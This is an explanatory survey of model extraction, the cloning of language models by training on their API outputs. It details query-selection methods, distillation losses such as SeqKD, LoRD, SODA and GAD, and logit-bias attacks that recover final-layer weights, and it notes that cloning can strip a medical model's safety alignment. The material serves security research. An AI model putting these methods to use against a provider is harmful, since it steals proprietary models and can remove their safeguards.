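# Cloning a language model from its outputs, and what knowing its pre-trained base adds

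## What it means to clone a language model

Cloning a language model means training a second model to behave like the first, using only the first model's answers as training data. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing, and RAND's *Model Extraction* describes it as duplicating what a model does by querying it. The model under attack is called the victim, and the attacker can query it but cannot inspect its internals. The model that the attacker trains is called the clone. Papers also call it a surrogate, substitute, student or extracted model.

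In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, began selling access to Composer 2, a model for software engineering. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had made public, and trained it further on code. Customers pay by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and prices start at $0.50 per million tokens of input, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). A customer could try to clone Composer 2 by saving everything it returns, pairing each answer with the request that produced it, and training another model on the pairs. If this worked, the customer would have their own coding model and could stop paying for Cursor's.

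Jahan and Sun (2025) cloned a medical model, Meditron-7B, in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets, then trained Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model whose weights anyone can download, on 25,000 of the answers. The training needed only one graphics processor, and the attack cost about $12.

The most obvious motive for cloning a model is to get a cheap substitute for a service that charges for every use. An attacker can also sell the clone as a rival product. Others want a copy on their own machines so they can look inside it for inputs that make it fail, then try those inputs on the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls this reconnaissance. Researchers with no hostile aim also study open models as stand-ins for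 closed ones they cannot inspect, though *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that two models with similar predictions can still differ sharply in which parts of the input caused those predictions.

### From a base model to a clone

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token better. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. A family such as Llama 3 contains many checkpoints, of different sizes and from different stages of training, so the family name alone does not identify which checkpoint someone used.

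Fine-tuning is further training of a checkpoint, called the base model, on a smaller, targeted dataset. The resulting model can be close to its base or far from it. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) worked with victims close to their base. They took BERT, a language model released by Google, added one small task-specific layer and trained the whole model on labelled examples. Composer 2 went through much more training. Cursor continued pre-training its base, Kimi, on a large body of code, fine-tuned it briefly, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to a Cursor executive cited in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), only about a quarter of the computation behind the final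 model went into the Kimi base. Both victims have a public base, but knowing it presumably tells an attacker less about Composer 2 than about a lightly adjusted BERT.

Adjusting all the weights in an eight-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory. The usual way to reduce this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the base weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, $U$ and $V$, to a weight matrix $W$. The layer then computes with $W + UV$, and training changes only $U$ and $V$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, $U$ and $V$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Jahan and Sun used rank 8 throughout. Everything such a clone learned from the victim is in the small added matrices, and the rest of its knowledge comes from whichever base the attacker picked.

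A firm that sells a fine-tuned model normally keeps the checkpoint on its own servers and offers an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends a question and gets an answer back. The attacker uses the same door as everyone else. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, write the procedure in a form that covers nearly all the work on the subject:

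$$\mathcal{D} = \{(q_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}, \qquad f_{\text{clone}} = \text{Train}(\mathcal{D})$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $r_i$ is the victim's answer to it, and $B$ is the query budget, the number of questions the attacker asks. The attacker picks or writes the questions, submits them, trains on the stored question-answer pairs, and then tests the clone on questions held back from training. Krishna and colleagues used 67,349 queries to copy a classifier of film reviews, at a cost of about $62, and 471,350 in their most expensive attack, which cost about $516. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 queries per attack by default. The attacker must also choose which checkpoint to start training from, which the formula omits.

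Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, faster ones. A cloner uses the same technique on someone else's model, usually against the owner's wishes.

The victim's answers can be hard labels or soft labels, and soft labels carry more information. In one experiment by Krishna and colleagues, the victim gave a string of words a 76.54% probability of being negative. The hard label is only "negative". The soft label is the whole distribution, 76.54% negative and 23.46% positive, from which the clone can also learn how close the decision was. With a chat model, each token of the reply is a hard label, chosen from a vocabulary that may have 100,000 entries, and the soft label would be the full list of probabilities at each step.

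### What the attacker can see and what the attacker knows

Jagielski and colleagues rank attackers by what a query returns. From least to most access, it can return the label alone; the label with a confidence score; the scores of the few most likely labels; the scores of all labels; or the logits, which are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities in its last step. More access should produce a better copy, but the gain can be small. When Krishna and colleagues gave the clone only labels, without probabilities, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on film reviews, from 77.8% to 77.1% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 66.8% to 66.0% on yes-or-no questions. These tasks have only two or three possible answers, so the probabilities add little to the label. The result may not hold for free text, where the model chooses from a much larger vocabulary.

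Most APIs for large language models now return only text, as *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) observes, and Liu and colleagues assume this throughout their comparison of attacks. But some APIs have a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely, and a patient attacker can use it to work out probabilities that the API does not show. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) noted that some providers had withdrawn the setting and others had kept it.

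Whether the attacker knows the victim's base is separate from what kind of output the attacker receives. An attacker who receives only text may have read in the news which base the victim has, and one who receives full probabilities may have no idea. Jagielski and colleagues class knowledge of the base as deployment knowledge, together with the architecture and the training procedure, and they already mention victims that developers had fine-tuned from public models such as BERT. Published experiments make different assumptions about this knowledge, which makes their results harder to compare. In Krishna and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker starts from the same public BERT as the victim. Liu and colleagues let the attacker use public information about the victim's model family, and Sun and colleagues assume no knowledge of the family at all.

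### Weight theft, parameter recovery and data extraction

Three other kinds of theft often go by the same names as cloning. The simplest is breaking into a server and copying the checkpoint, which gives the thief the victim model's exact weights without querying it. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) calls this direct model theft and distinguishes it from extraction.

Parameter recovery also aims at the true weights, but by calculation from the answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did it to models that OpenAI was selling at the time. Their method rests on the shape of the last layer. For a prompt $p$, the model first computes a hidden vector $g(p)$ of $h$ numbers and then multiplies it by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

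$$\text{logits}(p) = W \cdot g(p), \qquad h \ll l$$

Each answer is a list of $l$ numbers, but all such lists lie in a space of only $h$ dimensions. Once an attacker has collected enough lists, every new one is a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of lists needed to reach this point reveals $h$, the width of the model. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, then recovers $W$ up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. The API returned only the log-probabilities of the top five tokens, so the team used logit bias to push other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, until it had reconstructed the full list.

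Carlini and colleagues obtained the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and learned that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000 but did not complete it, to keep the model's weights secure. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. One layer is far from a working model, and the team saw no obvious way to extract the next. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examined the layer before the last and found that queries cannot determine most of its parameters.

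One obstacle to recovering the victim's weights is that different weights can produce the same outputs. In many neural networks, you can multiply the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and divide the weights coming out by the same number without changing any output. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that no number of queries can identify the victim's actual weights in such networks.

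Knowing the base makes parameter recovery much easier in one situation, when the owner left the base unchanged and trained only the last layer. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, lists attacks that recover a fine-tuned classification layer when the attacker knows the public model beneath it. The attacker can run the public model to compute the vector $g(p)$, read the logits from the API and solve for $W$ as a set of linear equations. If fine-tuning also changed the lower layers, the attacker's vectors no longer match the victim's, and the equations no longer hold exactly.

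Data extraction instead aims to recover the text on which the victim was trained. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports recovering 45.5% of a test set of training code from StarCoder2-15B, an open coding model. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) targets the smaller private datasets that firms use for fine-tuning. A cloner may recover neither kind of data, since the victim's answers to new questions are enough to train on. These terms are used loosely, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes cloning, parameter recovery and data extraction all as model extraction.

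A clone has its own weights, which the victim's answers do not uniquely determine. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) searched for sets of clones that matched a victim about equally well, on tabular data, medical images and text. Clones within a set could still differ considerably in other ways, such as how evenly they treated different groups of people.

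### Victims with a public base and victims with a private one

How much knowing the base can help depends first on whether anyone besides the victim's owner can obtain it. If the victim is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the attacker can download the same checkpoint the owner started from and train the clone from it. Krishna and colleagues' BERT classifiers and Composer 2 were both fine-tuned from public models.

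A victim's base can also be available to download without an attacker knowing which model it is. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it did not name Kimi K2.5 as the base, and it confirmed the base only after users had found references to Kimi. Some experiments start the clone from a relative of the victim instead of from the victim's base. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of attacks, the victim is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the clone starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Meta released both, but the clone has about a ninth of the victim's parameters, so the two cannot have started from the same checkpoint. Results from such pairs are evidence about the effect of knowing the victim's model family, and only indirect evidence about the effect of having its exact base.

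When the victim's pre-trained base is private, an attacker can't train the clone from it and has to choose some other model to start from. *Let Them Steal* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to clone OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on medical, financial and legal questions. Sun and colleagues copy how GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade other models' answers. Google's Gemini also has a private base, and according to an NBC News report listed in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Google said that attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts in trying to clone it. An outsider might learn a good deal about the pre-trained checkpoints behind these models but still couldn't train from them, because their owners have never released the weights.

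## How a clone is trained from the victim's answers

An attacker who has chosen questions and collected the victim's answers still has to turn the pairs into training examples and fit the clone to them. Zhao and colleagues write the fitting as a search for the model that departs least from the collected answers:

$$f_{\text{clone}} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathcal{L}\big(f(q_i),\, r_i\big)$$

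Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which grows with the difference between the clone's output and the victim's answer, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models the attacker considers. In practice, training starts from one base checkpoint and changes it in small steps, so the choice of base limits which models in $\mathcal{H}$ the attacker is likely to reach.

### Choosing the questions

In the founding experiment on language models, Krishna and colleagues showed that the questions do not have to make sense. They fine-tuned BERT on four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (the SST2 dataset), judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or has no bearing on another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a paragraph (SQuAD), and answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ). They then queried these victims with either strings of words picked at random from a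 Wikipedia vocabulary or real text from Wikipedia, without drawing on the victims' training data. For MNLI, which takes a pair of sentences, they made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first with random ones. For the question-answering tasks, they made each question by drawing words from the paragraph, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark.

With as many queries as the victim had training examples, the clone trained on nonsense scored 90.1% on film reviews, against the victim's 93.1%. On SQuAD its F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 79.1 against the victim's 90.6. Using Wikipedia text instead raised the scores to 91.4% and 86.1. On BoolQ, training on nonsense did not converge.

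Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random seed. The five agreed with one another at an F1 of 90.4 on real test questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia-based queries and 41.2 on nonsense queries. Much of what a victim returns for a nonsense query therefore depends on the random seed and has little to do with the task, which helps explain why real text works better. Clones also learned more from queries on which the five victims agreed, especially when the training set was small.

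Attackers can now have another language model write the questions. In *Last One Standing*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 2,000 short texts for each of four classification tasks, given little more than a description of the topic. Clones trained using these texts were in most cases about as good as clones trained using 2,000 texts from the same source as the victim's own training data, and on two of the tasks they were sometimes better. At least for simple classifiers, keeping the fine-tuning data secret does little to protect the owner.

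A large pool of natural questions contains many that are nearly the same, and these waste queries, which matters more when the attacker can send only a few. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied victims compressed to run on phones and other small devices. Its method, CLIQ, groups a pool of questions by meaning and has a strong language model write a few new questions for each group. With 1,000 queries, a clone trained this way scored 84.35 on BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, while a clone trained on ordinary questions scored 77.97. CLIQ changes both the coverage of the questions and who wrote them, so the comparison does not show which mattered. The score also does not directly measure how closely the clone matches the victim. The 7-billion-parameter victim itself scored only about 84 in the same evaluation, so the reference texts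 were evidently not its own answers.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) designed QEDKS, described in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, for specialist fields such as medicine and finance. Unlike CLIQ, which fixes its questions in advance, QEDKS chooses them as it goes. The attacker starts with a few open-ended questions that contain no specialist terms and extracts the names of concepts from the victim's answers. The attacker then asks four questions about each concept: what it is, what types it has, what it does and what larger thing it belongs to. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the first question asks for a definition. If the victim's answer covers several topics, the program splits it up and sends a follow-up question on each part, such as how anaphylaxis affects breathing.

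To target the clone's weaknesses, the program has the clone draft an answer to every waiting question. It then sends the victim the question whose draft has the highest perplexity, meaning the clone gave the words of its answer low probability. If the two models' answers differ too much, the program asks the victim in another query to explain the clone's mistake.

Li and colleagues tested QEDKS with 500 queries to GPT-4.1. A clone built on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 49.0% to 62.0% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions on which the victim scored 75.5%. Two older methods reached 58.1% and 60.5% with the same number of queries. With this base, QEDKS had the highest score on five of the six tests and narrowly missed it on the sixth, which covers chemicals and proteins. Removing the follow-up questions cut the MedQA score to 59.1%, and removing the feedback from the clone's errors cut it to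 58.9%. The published algorithm requests an explanation in addition to that round's ordinary query, so the actual number of calls may be somewhat higher than the stated 500.

### From answers to training examples

Collecting answers mostly takes money and patience, but what the attacker keeps from each answer affects what the clone learns. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) used a fixed template to put 100,000 SQuAD questions to ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked for the exact answer and the sentence it came from, in a standard format that a program could read, and let the model reply that it was unsure. About one request in six failed or returned an unusable answer. The remaining 83,335 answers took 48 hours to collect and cost $50, whereas the team estimated that a commercial labelling service would cost $3,600.

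The researchers trained several small models on ChatGPT's answers. The best, RoBERTa Large, a relative of BERT, matched ChatGPT's answer word for word on 73% of held-out questions. Part of that similarity isn't due to copying, since two models that both answer correctly will often use the same words. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same kinds of models on SQuAD's original human answers. The clones' exact-match similarity to ChatGPT was at most 10.49% higher than that of the models trained on human answers.

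Model Leeching keeps only the parsed answer from each reply. Most other attacks keep the whole reply, including its explanations, tone and layout. A clone trained on whole replies can learn the victim's style as well as its answers, while one trained only on parsed answers will tend to give an answer and nothing else.

In either case, the attacker joins each question and its answer into one text and computes the loss only on the answer. The clone is meant to learn how the victim replies, so it doesn't need to learn to write the attacker's questions.

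### Training on text and training on probabilities

If the attacker has only text, the usual loss is next-token cross-entropy. Write $r_{i,j}$ for the $j$-th token of the victim's answer to question $q_i$, and $P_\theta$ for the probability that the clone, with weights $\theta$, gives to a token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j}\log P_\theta\big(r_{i,j} \mid q_i,\, r_{i,<j}\big)$$

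At each position, the clone receives the question and the victim's answer up to that point, and the loss is lower the more probability the clone gives to the victim's next token. Training on whole answers this way is called sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD). It is the simplest form of cloning, and researchers use it as the baseline for newer methods.

An attacker who can see the victim's probabilities $P_{\text{vic}}$ can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which compares the two models on every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$:

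$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = \sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j}\sum_{v \in V} P_{\text{vic}}(v \mid q_i, r_{i,<j})\,\log\frac{P_{\text{vic}}(v \mid q_i, r_{i,<j})}{P_\theta(v \mid q_i, r_{i,<j})}$$

Suppose the clone assigns a 60% probability of "negative" to the string of words that Krishna and colleagues' victim rated 76.54% negative. With only the victim's label to train on, the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$, and it keeps falling until the clone assigns 100%, which overshoots the victim. With the victim's probabilities, the KL loss is about 0.06 and reaches zero when the clone also assigns 76.54%.

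An attacker can also learn the victim's probabilities from its text, but this takes many answers to similar questions. If the victim samples its tokens from its probabilities, the cross-entropy averaged over many answers equals the KL divergence plus a constant that the clone cannot affect, so minimising one minimises the other. This approach fails if the victim always returns its most likely token, because repeating a question then reveals nothing new. Liu and colleagues collected their victim's answers under this setting.

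Likelihood-based losses such as KL divergence also become hard to apply when the two models split text into tokens differently, because there is then no shared list of tokens to compare (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*).

Training a clone without the victim's probabilities lowered its accuracy by less than one point on Krishna and colleagues' classification tasks. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compared training on text with training on probabilities when copying GPT-3.5-turbo, whose API returned probabilities for candidate words. The clone started from Llama 3 8B and learned from 64 questions. On a test of physical common sense, it scored 76.0% after training on text and 75.9% after training on probabilities. On TruthfulQA, a test built around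 common misconceptions, it scored 38.1% with text and 46.3% with probabilities. This second comparison is weak evidence, because the text-only result varied by 17 points between runs and the victim scored only 41.4%. The evidence so far gives an owner no strong reason to expect that hiding probabilities will prevent cloning, though nobody has shown that probabilities are worthless when the output is long free text.

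### Methods that use the clone's own answers

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of plain imitation. It shows the clone good answers but never marks any of the clone's own habits as bad. It also trains the clone only to continue the victim's text, whereas in use the clone must continue its own. If the clone writes a poor fifth word, it must continue from text that the training data may never have covered, and the error can grow. Researchers call this exposure bias. Three recent methods try to correct it by having the clone produce answers during the attack and comparing them with the victim's. All three need only text from the API.

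LoRD, the method of Liang and colleagues, ranks the clone's own answers. Training runs in periods. The clone as it stood at the end of one period writes two answers to the same question. The program then checks how the probability of each has changed in the current clone, which has had further training guided by the victim's answer. If an answer has become more likely, it presumably lies in the victim's direction. The answer that gained more becomes the positive example $y^+$ and the other the negative example $y^-$. With $r$ for the victim's answer, the loss for one question is

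$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LoRD}} = \log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid q)}{P_\theta(y^+\mid q)} + \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid q)}{P_\theta(r\mid q)}\right)$$

The first term makes the clone prefer its better answer to its worse one. The second term pulls the clone towards the victim's answer, and the clip function limits how strongly. When neither of the clone's answers gives a clear enough signal, as often happens early in training, the victim's answer replaces $y^+$.

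LoRD is meant to reduce the number of answers the attacker has to buy from the victim by having the clone explore many possible wordings by itself. Its gains over plain imitation varied by task. With 16 queries on Finnish-to-English translation, the clone's BLEU-4 score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, rose from 0.085 before training to 0.173 with imitation and 0.196 with LoRD. The victim scored 0.252. On Czech, imitation reached 0.245 and LoRD 0.249, and on summarisation Liang and colleagues found no statistical difference between the two methods.

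SODA is simpler. Before any training, the clone's base answers every question once. The attacker pairs each of these answers, $y^s$, with the victim's answer $r$ and labels the victim's as the better one. After a short period of plain imitation, which produces a reference model $P_w$, training uses direct preference optimisation, a standard way to teach a model from pairs of better and worse answers:

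$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SODA}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(r\mid q)}{P_w(r\mid q)} - \beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^s\mid q)}{P_w(y^s\mid q)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the clone must stay to the reference model. The loss falls as the clone becomes more likely than the reference to give the victim's answer and less likely to give its own old one. Chen and colleagues argue that the negative examples should come from the clone's own base, because training against another model's poor answers would correct mistakes that this clone does not make.

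All of this assumes that the victim's answer is nearly always better than the clone's. That is reasonable when a small clone copies a leading commercial model, but weaker for larger clones. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 50.0 before any copying, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat, so many of the answers from such a base that SODA would mark as worse were probably fine.

GAD, which stands for generative adversarial distillation and comes from Ye and colleagues, replaces fixed pairs with a second model. This discriminator starts as a copy of the clone with an added output that gives each answer a score. It learns to score the victim's answers above the clone's, while the clone learns to write answers that score highly. If $D$ is the discriminator's score and $G(q)$ the clone's answer, the two train against each other on

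$$\max_G \min_D\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(r) - D(G(q))\big)\big]$$

Gradients cannot pass through the random sampling of words, so the clone is trained by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as the reward. The discriminator has to keep training too. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the clone learned to exploit its scoring within about 300 steps and began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the victim's.

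Ye and colleagues trained clones on 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat and had GPT-4o score the results. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score rose from 50.0 to 50.6 with imitation and to 52.1 with GAD, slightly above the victim's. On questions from another dataset, Dolly, imitation lowered the model's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. Yet the imitation clone copied GPT-5-Chat's phrasing more closely, sharing more short word sequences with it than the GAD clone did.

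GAD takes a lot of compute, because it trains two models and the clone must write several answers to each question at every step. Chen and colleagues report that SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons while training ten times faster and using 27% less peak memory. But it isn't settled whether either method is better than plain imitation (SeqKD). When Liu and colleagues gave six attacks the same 1,000 queries, SODA's average task score was almost identical to SeqKD's, and GAD's and LoRD's were lower. GAD may need more data than that, since Ye and colleagues used 200,000 answers.

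### How many questions an attack needs

Krishna and colleagues measured the effect of the query budget by training clones with several budgets, ranging from a tenth to ten times the victim's number of training examples. The scores below are for clones trained on Wikipedia-based queries and show accuracy in per cent, except for SQuAD, where they show F1.

| | SST2 | MNLI | SQuAD | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
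| Victim's score | 93.1 | 85.8 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Queries at 1× | 67,349 | 392,702 | 87,599 | 9,427 |
| Cost at 1× | $62.35 | $387.82 | $115.01 | $5.42 |
| Clone's score at 0.1× | 89.6 | 68.0 | 72.4 | 62.1 |
| Clone's score at 0.2× | 90.6 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 63.1 |
| Clone's score at 0.5× | 91.7 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 64.7 |
| Clone's score at 1× | 91.4 | 77.8 | 86.1 | 66.8 |
| Clone's score at 2× | 91.6 | 78.9 | 87.4 | 67.6 |
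| Clone's score at 5× | 91.2 | 79.7 | 88.4 | 69.8 |
| Clone's score at 10× | 91.4 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 70.3 |

The right query budget depends heavily on the task, and the early queries bring most of the benefit. For film reviews, a tenth of the queries, costing about $6, brought the clone within four points of the victim, and queries beyond half the full set brought no further improvement. BoolQ was harder, and with the smallest budget the clone did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer, which is right 62.1% of the time. A final run with 50 times the data cost $516 and reached 72.7%.

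Later experiments succeeded with far fewer queries, partly because the bases had improved. Wen and colleagues copied classifiers built on GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each clone on the victim's labels alone, using LoRA and starting from the victim's own base, which they assumed the attacker knew. On DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 categories, about 1,000 queries gave a clone that agreed with the victim on more than 80% of inputs, for all three bases. That agreement is high, but the victims had learned a narrow task from very little data. The LoRA victims for DBPedia had only 300 training examples, fewer than the attacker's queries. No clone started from a different base, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement came from having the correct one.

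For general chat models, some studies used even fewer queries. Ding and colleagues saw rapid gains up to about 300 queries and little improvement after that. In Li and colleagues' medical test, the QEDKS clone reached 59.5% with 150 queries and 62.0% with 500. Liang and colleagues used fewer than 100 per task and report that more queries helped only slightly. These clones started from capable base models, and a few hundred examples may do little more than show the model which of its existing abilities to use and how to format the answer.

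Liu and colleagues found that a larger query budget can even make the clone worse. They ran four attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to copy Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The task score is the average accuracy on six tests. Fidelity is the BERTScore between the clone's and the victim's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts. It is rescaled so that unrelated texts score near zero, which is why the values look much lower than Ding and colleagues'. Each cell lists the results from the smallest query budget to the largest.

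| Attack | Task score (%) | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70 / 61.10 / 60.54 | 0.343 / 0.337 / 0.139 | 0.121 / 0.124 / 0.464 |
| SODA | 60.86 / 61.12 / 61.44 | 0.344 / 0.338 / 0.159 | 0.122 / 0.122 / 0.406 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 / 61.05 / 56.30 | 0.337 / 0.073 / −0.009 | 0.122 / 0.055 / 0.048 |
| QEDKS | 59.88 / 59.10 / 57.69 | 0.350 / 0.349 / 0.350 | 0.123 / 0.119 / 0.123 |

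Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one. With 10,000 queries, the SeqKD clone still did about as well on the tests as before, but nearly half of its four-token sequences were repeats and its answers had become much less like the victim's. SODA's extra training on preference pairs barely helped. Model Leeching lost fidelity because it trains on bare answers, while the victim writes full replies. QEDKS kept its fidelity but lost two points of task score.

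Liu and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for each budget, so settings that suited 1,000 answers may have suited 10,000 badly. Their result therefore does not show that more data harms a clone in general. Length of training alone cannot explain the drop in fidelity, because the QEDKS clone went over its data twice, in smaller batches and at a higher learning rate than the SeqKD clone, and its fidelity did not fall. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each attack gathers and uses answers, but they did not isolate a cause.

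The fidelity of 0.343 at 100 queries probably mostly reflects Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as Meta released it. SeqKD went through its data once and adjusted the weights after every 32 examples or more, so 100 answers gave the clone at most four small adjustments, too few to change the model much. This would also explain why four quite different attacks scored within 0.013 of one another at this budget. The published tables don't include a score for the model before this training, which would settle the question. If this reading is right, a clone can score well after an attack with very few queries largely because its starting model already resembled the victim.

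## Agreement with the victim and skill at the task

A clone can do well in an evaluation because it copied the victim closely, or because its base model was already good at the task. A single score can't show which explanation is right, so researchers compare the clone's answers with both the true answers and the victim's.

### Task score, agreement and functional equivalence

The task score is the share of test questions that the clone answers correctly. Agreement is the share on which the clone gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. If $y$ is the true answer to question $q$, then

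$$\text{task score} = \Pr_{(q,y)}\big[f_{\text{clone}}(q) = y\big], \qquad \text{agreement} = \Pr_{q}\big[f_{\text{clone}}(q) = f_{\text{victim}}(q)\big]$$

Agreement and task score both depend on which questions are in the test. Functional equivalence is a stricter standard that does not depend on a test set. Two models are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, including inputs that no customer would send. Equivalent models agree perfectly and get equal task scores on any test, but two models can agree perfectly on one test without being equivalent.

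Jagielski and colleagues link these measures to the attacker's goal. A thief who needs a cheap substitute wants a high task score, and benefits if the clone is right in some cases where the victim is wrong. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants the clone to match the victim even in its mistakes, because an input that causes an error in the clone is then more likely to cause one in the victim. Agreement in confidence also helps with membership inference, which is working out whether a particular example was in the victim's training data.

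To outscore its victim on a task, a clone has to disagree with it on some questions. Suppose the victim answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A clone that repeats all the victim's answers has 100% agreement and a 60% task score, while a clone that answers every question correctly has 60% agreement and a 100% task score.

Agreement with the victim and skill at the task can conflict. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a second network of the same design. With few training images, the copy was more accurate than the original. As they added images, agreement rose and the copy's accuracy fell. When they instead distilled a combination of three networks that was more accurate than the copy, agreement and accuracy rose together. A small clone of a much stronger model is probably closer to this second case, so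 copying more faithfully should usually make it better at the task too. If the clone's base is about as good as the victim, the attacker may have to choose between agreement and skill.

Functional equivalence is out of reach for language models. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks give a constant output everywhere except in a tiny region of the input space, which an attacker may need exponentially many queries to find. Checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with the weights of both, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Jagielski and colleagues' own attack recovers an equivalent model only for networks with one hidden layer. The larger BERT model has 24 layers, but according to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, earlier attacks of this kind had worked on models with at most three hidden layers, trained on random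 data.

### How much agreement to expect without copying

Two models that are both good at a task will often agree even if neither has learned anything from the other. The three-way inference task (MNLI) that Krishna and colleagues used shows how much. The victim was right on 85.8% of the test questions, and the clone trained on Wikipedia-based queries was right on 77.8%. These two scores alone limit what the agreement can be:

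- **The minimum is 63.6%.** Agreement is lowest if the two models never make a mistake on the same question. The victim's mistakes then take up 14.2% of the questions and the clone's another 22.2%. On the remaining 63.6%, both are right and so must agree.
- **The maximum is 92.0%.** The victim is right on 8.0% more of the questions than the clone, so on at least that many the victim is right and the clone wrong. They could agree on all the others, provided they also choose the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.
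- **Independent errors would give about 68%.** Both would be right on 0.858 × 0.778 = 66.75% of questions and both wrong on 0.142 × 0.222 = 3.15%. Each question has two wrong answers. If both models spread their errors evenly, they would pick the same one half the time, which adds 1.58% and brings the total to 68.3%.

The clone and the victim gave the same answer on 82.2% of questions, about 14 points more than if their errors were independent. This figure also limits how many of the victim's mistakes the clone could have repeated. Identical mistakes made up at least 4.4% of the questions, if the clone was right only where the victim was right and the two therefore shared correct answers on 77.8%. They made up at most 9.3%, if the two gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong. The clone therefore repeated between 31% and 65% of the victim's mistakes, compared with 11% if errors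 were independent.

This still doesn't prove that the clone learned those mistakes from the victim. Some questions are hard or have a doubtful official answer, and most models will get them wrong in the same way. Both models also started from BERT, which could have given them some of the same errors.

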